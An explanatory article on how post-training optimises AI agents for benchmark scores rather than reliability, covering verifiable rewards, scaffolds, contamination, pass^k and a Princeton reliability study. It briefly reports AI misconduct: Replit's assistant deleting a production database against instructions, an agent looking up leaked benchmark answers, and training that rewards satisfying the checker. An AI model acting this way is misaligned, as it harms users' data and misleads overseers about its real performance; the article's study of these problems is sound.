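# Benchmark Scores and User-Facing Reliability as Competing Objectives in the Post-Training of AI Agents

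## What post-training optimises and what users need from an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, repeatedly running a command or calling another tool, reading the result, and choosing the next step. Developers train the model in two broad phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict text. Post-training is everything afterwards, chiefly fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, and it teaches the model to do tasks such as repairing a program or handling a customer's refund. Developers measure the result largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks, but users care whether the agent does their own work on their own machines without unpleasant surprises. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was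 the most frequent concern about AI.

An agent's benchmark score and its dependability often improve together, but not always. *Aligning to What?* (2025), an account by the Chinese company MiniMax of how it trained its M2 model, calls the two goals "sometimes conflicting". The conflict arises from how agents are trained, as a single task will show.

### One coding task, from bug to update

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team turns bug fixes in open-source libraries into training tasks. Its pipeline starts with an accepted pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that contains both a fix and new tests. It separates the fix from the tests, restores the bug, and packages the library in a container (a self-contained software environment) with a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code; otherwise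 the task goes back for rework. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), by MiniMax, describes two kinds of test for bug fixes. Some must go from failing to passing, while others passed before the fix and must still pass. The second kind guards against fixes that break something else.

A model that has only been pre-trained would perform poorly here, so developers begin with fine-tuning. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document a complete pipeline at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. They fine-tuned a public base model on 9.01 million examples, including many recordings of other models using tools. The model learns to reproduce only the assistant's side of each recording, while user messages and tool outputs serve as context.

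Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation with trial and error. In the coding-agent stage of Rufus-Air, the model receives a task in plain language and one tool, which runs a shell command in a sandbox and returns the output. Over tens to hundreds of calls, it explores the files, edits them, runs the program and reads the errors. The software that assembles the prompt, executes the commands and returns the results is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. When the attempt ends, the training system runs the tests on the sandbox as the model left it. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A reward computed by an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, groups test execution with compilation and code-coverage checks, and attributes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to Lambert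 and colleagues (2024).

A single reward of 1 or 0 provides little information, so the model attempts the same task several times. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, which puts each success 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the model's weights, making the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the system drops the task from that batch. The process then repeats with the updated model. The system periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and developers later decide which checkpoint to develop further or release.

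Pass/fail rewards initially give the same credit to two attempts with the same test result, even if the model traced the bug to its cause in one and stumbled on a working patch in the other. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, treat this as a defect. Their method has the model compare its own attempts and adds a small bonus for better debugging, but never ranks a failed attempt above a successful one.

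### The two objectives in symbols

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ for a task and $\tau$ for the full record of an attempt. Training and selection for a benchmark aim to maximise

$$J_{\text{bench}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,s_0)}\big[g(x,\tau)\big]$$

where $B$ is the fixed task set, $s_0$ the developer's setup and $g$ the automatic grader. What users need is closer to

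$$J_{\text{user}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)\sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,s)}\big[v(x,\tau)-c(x,\tau)\big]$$

where $U$ is the mix of tasks and setups that users bring, $v$ the worth of the work to them, and $c$ what the attempt costs them in damage, repair and checking. A developer can compute the top expression overnight. Nobody can compute the lower one, because no one holds a representative sample of $U$ or a meter for $v$ and $c$. The benchmark score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and it can part from its object in four places.

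| | Benchmark objective | Reliability objective |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set that the developer can grade | Whatever users bring |
| Conditions | The developer's scaffold, tools and prompts | Users' own tools, files, wording and faults |
| Grader | An automatic check | The user's actual purpose |
| Failure | Usually 0, whatever went wrong | Anything from a lost minute to a lost database |

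Training needs tasks that a program can check. *The Verification Horizon* reports that researchers compromise by rewriting tasks to suit the verifier, discarding those that are hard to grade automatically, or grading only some aspects of the result. Training also learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so tasks that the model always or never completes provide no useful signal, which narrows the set further. Chang and colleagues began their general tool-use stage with 10,000 synthetic tasks and kept about 2,000. For the coding agent, they also removed tasks that need more than one container. Each filter makes engineering sense, but the remaining tasks are checkable and moderately difficult for the current model, and users' work may be neither.

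*The MiniMax-M2 Series* counts everything outside the model's output as environment, including the scaffold, so training adapts the model to the scaffold too. The Amazon team tested every agent skill except web search in the scaffold it had used to train that skill, but a user may have a different one. MiniMax found during the development of M2 that a version with respectable benchmark scores did far worse when the team changed the scaffold.

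The general effect of changing the scaffold is less settled than that anecdote suggests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks: 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports no gain from the vendors' scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of 53 tasks in a minimal, model-neutral scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code. Some of the reported differences are also partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-4o's average reward on customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, but each setting had 15 tasks and the single-trial noise was 0.133.

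How much the choice of scaffold affects model rankings seems to depend largely on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher scores for closer agreement. The score was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. The scaffold may also change what users pay, even when the success rate hardly changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A token is a word or part of a word, and users usually pay by the token.

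Faults are another condition that differs between training and use. When a sandbox fails to start or a connection drops during training, Chang and colleagues remove the attempt from the comparison, and on one tool-use benchmark they retry runs that fail on tool errors. This keeps noise out of the measurement, but it also means an agent loses no points for handling these faults badly, even though users can still have a connection drop in the middle of a task.

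An automatic grader can pass wrong work (a false positive), which training then reinforces, or fail correct work (a false negative), which training then discourages. *The Verification Horizon* describes faulty tasks, including some whose instructions refer to private Slack discussions and some whose tests require a typo in the output because the original programmer made one. With such faults, a rising reward may show little more than that the agent is getting better at satisfying the checker. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) draws this conclusion about its own training run, even though its checker is a formal proof system, where one might expect little difference between passing the check and doing the task correctly.

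*Severity of failure.* Under a pass/fail reward, a badly formatted answer and a deleted file both earn 0. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Under the usual benchmark scoring, this would have counted as one failed task. Some rewards do treat failures differently, though not always as a user would. In the search stage of Rufus-Air, running out of budget without giving an answer is penalised more than giving a wrong final answer (−0.1 versus about 0).

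Predictability also affects $c$. An agent that always succeeds at eight of ten kinds of task and always fails at the other two scores 80%, and so does an agent that succeeds four times in five at every kind. The first agent's owner soon learns which two kinds not to delegate, but the second agent's owner has to check everything, and for many jobs the checking cancels out the saving.

### How benchmarks get into training

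Benchmarks shape a model well before post-training ends, serving as targets, templates and selection criteria, although in principle they only measure the result.

Developers target a benchmark directly when they adjust a training stage until the benchmark score rises. Chang and colleagues say they tuned their reasoning stage against GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and treated AIME, a mathematics competition, as a guardrail on which a small loss was acceptable. GPQA rose from 68.2 to 73.5, while scores on the two AIME years fell by 2.8 and 2.6 points, each less than the value of one problem. Developers can tune this way without showing the model any GPQA questions, because they use the score to choose the data and settings.

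A benchmark can also serve as a template for synthetic tasks. MiniMax wanted better performance on the kind of work that Terminal-Bench tests, so it built Terminal-Gym, a pipeline that converts Stack Overflow posts into terminal tasks with tests. For office work, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the company selected usable tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's office-task benchmark, and generated a much larger training corpus from them. Between M2.5 and M2.7, the score on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark graded by the firm Artificial Analysis, rose from 35 to 50. Users whose work resembles the GDPval tasks may well have benefited too. But the corpus is based on GDPval's definition of office work, and the score doesn't measure performance on work that this definition leaves out.

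The last route is the choice of checkpoint. In the competitive-programming stage of Rufus-Air, the developers carried forward step 33, where the score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, peaked at 75.9. Developers have to make some choice of this kind because more training is not always better. In the formal-verification run, the final checkpoint had a higher training reward (0.752) than an earlier one but scored lower on held-out tasks (0.539 against 0.581). The measure used to choose also matters. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 models, reports selecting the fine-tuned checkpoint most likely to succeed at least once in several attempts, on the theory that reinforcement learning will build on that potential. This is a reasonable way to choose a starting point for further training, but as a release criterion it would favour peak ability over consistency.

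Selecting checkpoints on a public benchmark also slightly inflates the published score, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly the result of luck. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) avoids this by choosing checkpoints on separate validation tasks and keeping Terminal-Bench for the final report. *Tulu 3* (2024) had earlier split its evaluation suite into benchmarks for development and unseen ones for the finished model. Such splits make the reported score less biased, but they don't bring users' tasks into the selection, because the validation tasks come from the same pool of checkable tasks as the training tasks.

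Contamination means that test items have leaked into the training data, so the model can recall an answer it should have to work out. Tuning, templates and selection can all raise a score without a leak. Chang and colleagues screened for leaks by sampling about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropping any training example that contained at least half of an item's phrases. This removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from a single synthetic corpus of terminal tasks. Further checks on mathematics and science brought the total to 4,187. The screen requires judgement. The team kept 11,874 matches with SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub bug fixes, because the shared text was generic testing code. The developers concede that the screen can also miss leaks. The first version of the screen for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, failed on one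 benchmark because of a preprocessing error.

Using a benchmark as a template for training data can come close to leaking its test set. If a developer seeds a training corpus with a benchmark's own tasks and then reports a score on those tasks, the test set has leaked. Leaks can also occur outside training. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of the official scaffolds of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, shows the agent worked examples that overlap with the test set.

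### Where the objectives agree, and where approval differs from both

Benchmark training can still benefit users, since a model must be able to do a task before it can do it reliably. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability $p$, it succeeds on five independent attempts in a row with probability $p^5$. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises the chance of five straight successes from about 8% to 59%. The programming stage of Rufus-Air seems to have produced this kind of gain. The share of problems solved on a single attempt rose by 7.3 points, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3, which suggests that the model mostly became more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Skills can also carry over to new settings. After training in synthetic environments, the same model gained 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real tool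 servers.

But capability only limits what an agent can do at best. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one very reliable within its range, so they measure capability and reliability separately.

User approval is a third quantity, distinct from both benchmark scores and reliability. Users can reject correct work because they changed their mind or misread the result, and they can approve work whose faults appear a month later. The Qwen Team accounts for this by having a model label conversations between engineers and a coding assistant in two separate fields, one for whether the user was satisfied and one for whether that verdict was fair. If the user criticises an assistant that followed its instructions correctly, the model records a negative mark in the first field and "unreasonable" in the second. The same paper notes that people who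 judge web pages tend to prefer visually impressive ones that do not work properly, and that a written list of criteria reduces this tendency. An agent trained on approval alone could learn to produce such pages.

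## How reliability is measured separately from the average score

Evaluators have to run each task repeatedly to tell a predictable agent from an erratic one with the same average score, and then decide what to count.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability $\rho$ on each independent attempt. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k=\rho^k .$$

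Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. A benchmark's score on either measure is the mean over its tasks. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As $k$ increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always or never solves the task.

Two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8.

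| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The two agents have the same average score, but B scores higher on pass@4 and A scores higher on pass^4. Which result matters depends on whether there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A programmer with a trustworthy test suite can ask for four patches and keep one that passes, so B is more useful. A company that runs the same job unattended every night has no such check and would be better off with A, at least for the eight jobs A can do.

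The order of calculation matters too. Raising the overall average of 0.8 to the fourth power gives 0.41 for both agents, which is wrong for A, so evaluators must compute pass^k for each task before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out how to do this from a limited number of runs. If a task has $C$ successes in $N$ runs, the unbiased estimates are

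$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

Both estimates are equivalent to listing every possible group of $k$ runs and taking the share of groups with at least one success, or with no failure. If agent B passes four of five runs on a task, only one of the five possible groups of four contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.2. Raising the observed success rate to the $k$th power is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For agent B, whose true pass^4 is 0.41, this shortcut averages 0.52 with five runs per task and 0.44 with twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows called Thinkingbox, uses the shortcut with twenty runs per task, where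 the bias is modest.

The formulas also assume that each run is a complete, fresh attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the effect of treating unit tests from a single attempt as separate runs. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0. Both passed 40% of their tests, and neither score measures performance over repeated attempts.

Together, the two measures can show what kind of improvement training has produced. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, which cover five business settings such as retail and banking support. Average success rose in every setting, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points. They found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but their estimates of pass^k rose. The tuned model had mostly become more consistent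 on tasks the original could already solve occasionally, much as Rufus-Air did in competitive programming. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though many of these changes were within sampling error.

### Four properties from safety engineering

Pass^k records only success and failure under fixed conditions, so it doesn't measure how an agent handles reworded requests, whether its confidence is justified, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for a fuller set of measures in the standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and railways, where failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

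Reliability here isn't meant in the strict engineering sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure and knowledge of the mix of tasks the system will face, and neither exists yet for agents.

*Consistency.* The main metric here is outcome consistency,

$$C_{\text{out}}=\text{average over tasks of }\big[1-4q(1-q)\big],$$

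where $q$ is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task contributes 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Given many runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, whereas its pass^k would be 0. The researchers accept this because they want to separate reliability from capability. Three further metrics compare the kinds of action an agent takes from run to run, the order of those actions, and the time and money it spends.

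*Robustness.* To measure sensitivity to wording, the evaluator runs the original tasks and then paraphrased versions, and takes the ratio of the two accuracies:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right).$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The same ratio serves for injected faults and for changes in data formats.

*Predictability.* After each task the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. The Brier score compares the stated confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, with the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

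$$P_{\text{brier}}=1-\text{average over tasks of }(y-c)^2 .$$

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which users need for different purposes. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If agent A reported 80% on all ten tasks, its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would be 0.84, but its owner could not tell which answers to check. If it reported 100% on the eight tasks it can do and 0% on the other two, it would score 1.

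*Safety.* A second model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each attempt and looks for breaches of set rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Each offending task gets the weight of its worst breach: 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score follows the textbook definition of risk as probability times severity:

$$R_{\text{Saf}}=1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}] .$$

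The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious harm is rare and an average would hide it. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look excellent. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which no gain in consistency can offset.

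That reason is sound, but it also counts against the safety score, which is itself an average. Over 100 tasks, one breach of the worst grade gives a score of 0.99, and so do four breaches of the mildest grade. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with a database would want the number of severe breaches reported separately.

### Results for fifteen models

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline half of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

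Every model attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The group also injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls and, in separate runs, renamed data fields and changed date formats.

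Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does, but they say differences in difficulty or test procedure may also contribute.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over both benchmarks. Accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These five agents show how the components combine:

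| Rank by reliability | Accuracy | Reliability | Outcome consistency | Brier score | Robustness | Safety (reported separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

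Across all 15 agents, the more accurate ones tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between accuracy and reliability. But an agent that is ten points more accurate typically scores only about 0.03 higher on reliability. Exceptions include the most accurate agent, which ranks third in reliability, and an agent that solves barely a quarter of its tasks but ranks above one that solves more than half.

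Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Princeton group attributes this to larger models having more ways of solving a task, which makes them vary more between runs. The formula probably accounts for some of the effect as well, because an agent that fails nearly every task on every run counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate, while the ten agents in between score 0.55 to 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues also use consistent failure to explain why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

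Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The difference in order matters much more to a company that has to audit what its agent did than to someone who only wants the answer.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence answers did little good for most models, with modest gains only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The tracker's three most accurate agents, all at 79% or 80%, have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, where higher is better. Each would have scored at least 0.83 if it had reported its own average success rate as its confidence on every task.

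The Brier score also complicates the comparison of accuracy with reliability, because it depends partly on accuracy. It accounts for about three quarters of the reliability gap between the first and last agents on the tracker. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. A new model can therefore raise its predictability, and its overall reliability, just by solving more tasks, without getting better at spotting its own failures. The same is true of calibration, so part of the reported progress in calibration may only reflect higher accuracy. If so, reliability apart from accuracy has improved even less than the aggregate suggests.

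Most models performed well despite faults and format changes, but their performance under rewording varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, though the fault test looks gentle. According to the paper's pseudocode, after injecting a fault, the software automatically retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About a tenth of the faults remain after the retries, so an agent sees an error in roughly 2% of its calls.

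Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, returned error messages to the agent and left it to recover. With faults in 15% to 20% of calls, success fell by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for one that writes critiques of its own mistakes. The experiment used older models and only 20 tasks, each run twice, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the Princeton scores near 1.0 are due as much to the test as to the agents.

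On safety, the newest models broke the rules much less often. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Does the finding survive its corrections?

The first version of the study contained a mistake in the consistency formula, which four outside readers reported. For each task, the formula divided the variance of the five runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate. It calculated the variance of the runs with the estimator used to infer a population's variance from a sample, which makes the result 1.25 times too large for five runs. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio exceeded 1, consistency came out negative, and the code replaced it with 0. The metric therefore measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

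*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of that first version, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The scores on the current tracker range from 55% to 87%, although the list of models and the GAIA setup have also changed. So the original figures made agents look less consistent than they were. Princeton University reports that the main trend held after the correction.

The corrected formula instead slightly overstates consistency, because a few runs can agree by chance. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and agent B scores 0.49 instead of 0.36. The researchers chose to describe the runs they had observed, without estimating what more runs would show. That choice is defensible, but it inflates the scores of the least consistent agents most.

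When the group audited its GAIA scaffold, it also found that the agent had access to a directory containing the correct answers. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website hosting a copy of the answers. Leaks like these inflate accuracy. If newer models were better at exploiting them, the leaks would also have exaggerated the gap between accuracy and reliability.

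The same audit revealed a missing software import that made every spreadsheet task fail, and a task that fails in all five runs counts as perfectly consistent. Princeton University fixed these faults for the final version and still found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The newest model in the study dates from 19 May 2026, and the group had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, so the trend may not hold for later models.

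The objection that the study used one scaffold per benchmark is harder to dismiss. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which the agent reruns a scientific paper's code and reports a result. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a scaffold that changes which tasks an agent fails could change its consistency and discrimination without changing its average. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat their tests in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many people use.

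CORE-Bench also produced a result that seems to contradict the Princeton one. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in Codex and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent in their outcomes and the number of tokens they used. Five agents from one company are a small sample, but the larger difference between the studies is difficulty. These agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, which limits how inconsistent their outcomes could be. An agent that averages 93% can't score below 0.74 on outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed, while one that averages 60% can score as low as 0.04. The two studies are therefore compatible, because accuracy forces outcomes to agree only when it is close to 100%.

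In the same experiment, high accuracy did not make the agents more predictable. They reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as failed commands in a run increased, but failed commands had no relation to whether the run succeeded. No agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures better than guessing. On τ-bench, by contrast, the Princeton group found severe overconfidence. An owner who learned to adjust for an agent's confidence on one kind of work could therefore be badly misled on another.

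The CORE-Bench result gives some support to the view that reliability will follow once accuracy is high enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and doubt that current agents are on course to reach it. They note that a straight line through their own data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject this projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Engineering experience makes this expectation reasonable, but their data do not test it.

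Reliability on the tracker trails accuracy by less than their raw ranges suggest, because reliability has less room to improve. The lowest reliability score is 0.69, which leaves only 0.31 to gain, while the lowest accuracy is 16.7%. The best reliability score covers 58% of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, and the best accuracy covers 76%.

### How much a ranking can bear

Repeated runs can give a false sense of precision, because five runs of one task are not five tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error in an average success rate $\bar p$ over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each:

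$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probability from task to task. More runs shrink only the term containing $N$. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the true uncertainty.

The same formula shows roughly how precisely 26 τ-bench tasks can measure an agent's average score. For an agent that averages 80% over five runs, the standard error is between 3.5 and 8 percentage points. It is lowest if the agent resembles B, which has the same chance of success on every task, and highest if it resembles A. This is the error in predicting the agent's average on other tasks of the same kind. The error is smaller for its average on these 26 tasks alone, and comparing two agents on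 the same tasks cancels some of it.

Estimates of pass^k are even noisier. With five runs, the estimate of pass^4 for a single task can only be 0, 0.2 or 1. For agent B, its standard error is 0.42, which is larger than the true value of 0.41. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the standard error to 0.13, which is small enough to distinguish B from A, but not from a slightly better agent that solves each task with probability 0.85 and has a pass^4 of 0.52.

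Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The usual formula gives an estimated error of zero, but an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time will succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty.

The tracker's top six agents all have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87. With five runs per task, and only 26 tasks on one of the two benchmarks, the order of these six is weak evidence for choosing one over another. The gap between them and the agents near 0.70 is much stronger evidence, and so is the broad trend, because random error can change the order of close scores far more easily than it can erase a two-year rise across 15 models. Adding tasks would do more than adding runs to settle the order at the top, because it would reduce the error from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs.

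## Training for steady results across repeated runs and different setups

Most post-training aims to raise average success, and it makes an agent more consistent only to the extent that a higher average does. To improve consistency further, developers can change what the training objective measures or the conditions in which the model trains. Repeated runs of one task in one setup are the simpler case, because basic calculus shows what each objective favours.

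### How much each target gains from a better success rate

Suppose the current model solves a task with probability $p$, and a training step raises $p$ slightly. Average success on the task rises by the same amount. For pass@k and pass^k, the chances of at least one success and of nothing but successes in $k$ attempts, the gain is the change in $p$ multiplied by a derivative:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1},\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,p^k=k\,p^{k-1}.$$

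These derivatives act as weights on each task. With $k=4$, a weak task and a strong one get very different treatment:

| Training target | Weight on improving $p$ | Weak task, $p=0.2$ | Strong task, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| pass@4 | $4(1-p)^3$ | 2.05 | 0.004 |
| pass^4 | $4p^3$ | 0.03 | 2.92 |
| Outcome consistency, $1-4p(1-p)$ | $8p-4$ | −2.4 | 3.2 |

Under pass@4, a small improvement on the weak task ($p=0.2$) raises the score about 500 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one ($p=0.9$), where the agent already succeeds at least once in four attempts 99.99% of the time. Under pass^4, the same improvement raises the score about 90 times as much on the strong task as on the weak one. At $p=0.2$, the agent succeeds on all four attempts once in 625 sets, and raising $p$ to 0.3 only brings that to about once in 123.

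The last row uses the Princeton group's consistency score as the training target. Its weight on the weak task is negative because an agent that succeeds one time in five can become more consistent by failing every time. Evaluators can sensibly report this score alongside accuracy, but a developer who maximised it alone would train the agent to always fail some tasks that it sometimes completes.

On any single task, average success, pass@k and pass^k all improve when $p$ rises. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for the first two and shows how they can conflict across tasks. A model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. For example, an update might raise $p$ by one percentage point on a task the model does poorly and lower it by three on a task it does well. Summed over the two tasks, average success would fall by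 two points but pass@4 would rise by about two, so the update would count as an improvement when training on pass@4.

Pass^4 has the opposite bias. An update that adds one point to the strong task and takes three from the weak one would raise the pass^4 score, although average success again falls by two. That update would suit a company that delegates only what its agent already does well, but it would hurt someone who brings a new kind of job every week.

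The usual algorithm for training agents, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), mildly favours the strong task. It divides the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 for the weak task and 0.3 for the strong one, so their weights are 2.5 and 3.3.

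That preference doesn't make an agent fully dependable, because a group of attempts with identical results provides no training signal. With 16 attempts per group, every attempt succeeds 19% of the time at $p=0.9$, 85% of the time at $p=0.99$ and 98% of the time at $p=0.999$. An agent near the 99.9% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for unsupervised, high-stakes work would therefore learn nothing from nearly all of its groups.

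### Exploration during training, consistency in use

Several groups train directly on pass@k. One practical reason, according to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), is that people often ask a model the same question several times and pick the answer they want, so a reward for single attempts does not match how they use it. This reason holds only where the user can discard the wrong attempts. That may not be possible when an agent takes actions such as issuing refunds, since four attempts may result in four refunds.

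The better argument for pass@k in agent training is that it encourages exploration. A model that has settled on one approach produces 16 similar attempts, and if the approach is wrong, all 16 fail and there is no success to reinforce. Reinforcement learning relies on variation between attempts, even though users would rather not see it in the finished agent. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes Pass@k Training, by Chen and colleagues (2025), as a way to balance trying new approaches against exploiting known ones. Pass@k Policy Optimization (PKPO), by Walder and Karkhanis (2025), bases the update on how useful a set of attempts is as a whole.

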